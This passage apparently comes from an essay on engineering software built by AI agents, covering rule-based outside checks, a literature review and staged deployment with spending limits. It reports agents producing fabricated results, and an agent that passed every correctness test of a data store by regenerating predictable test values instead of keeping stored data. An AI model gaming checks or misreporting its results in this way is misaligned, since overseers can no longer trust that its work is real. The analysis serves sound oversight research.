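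Gorinevski tested how much the rules covered by removing 49 items from a copy of the specification. The program blocked 32 of the removals (65%). It missed the removal of all five connections between components, a gap the project later closed. It also missed the removal of all ten of the rules themselves, because the test copy lacked a setting that protects them. All the projects belonged to one organisation, and Gorinevski did not compare the agents' work with and without the program. The fabricated results are good evidence that agents need outside checks, but the study can't show how much the program improved the finished software.

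Gorinevski argues that the rules remain sound when the model changes, which answers the worry about obsolete scaffolding. *Rethinking Software Engineering for Agentic AI Systems* (Alenezi, 2026), a review of 23 studies, goes further, concluding that how easy AI-assisted code is to maintain depends on the surrounding process, not on the model. The evidence for this is thin. In one experiment it cites, with 151 professional developers, AI cut median task time by 30.7%, and developers who later changed the code found it neither clearly easier nor harder to work with. As Alenezi describes it, the experiment compared work done with and without AI, not different ways of reviewing the code.

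An outside check is also limited by its rules. Krentsel and colleagues describe an agent that had to make a data store faster. It achieved a sixfold gain and passed every correctness test by regenerating the predictable test values on demand instead of storing them. The requirements didn't state that a data store must keep whatever its users put in it. More AI reviewers might not have helped, because they would have read the same incomplete requirements. Leveson similarly writes of older software that almost all software-related accidents have come from flawed requirements, not coding errors.

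Krentsel and colleagues therefore recommend treating software written by agents as possibly compromised until independent evidence shows otherwise, and releasing it in stages. The firm with the invoice agent could let it draft payments for a month while clerks continued to make the real ones, then compare the drafts with the clerks' payments. It could then allow the agent to pay ten long-standing suppliers, with the payment system enforcing limits of $500 a payment and 40 payments a month. The firm could lose at most $20,000 in that month, even if every payment were wrong. If the model's provider replaced it with a new version, the firm could return to the first stage and keep the same limits and checks.
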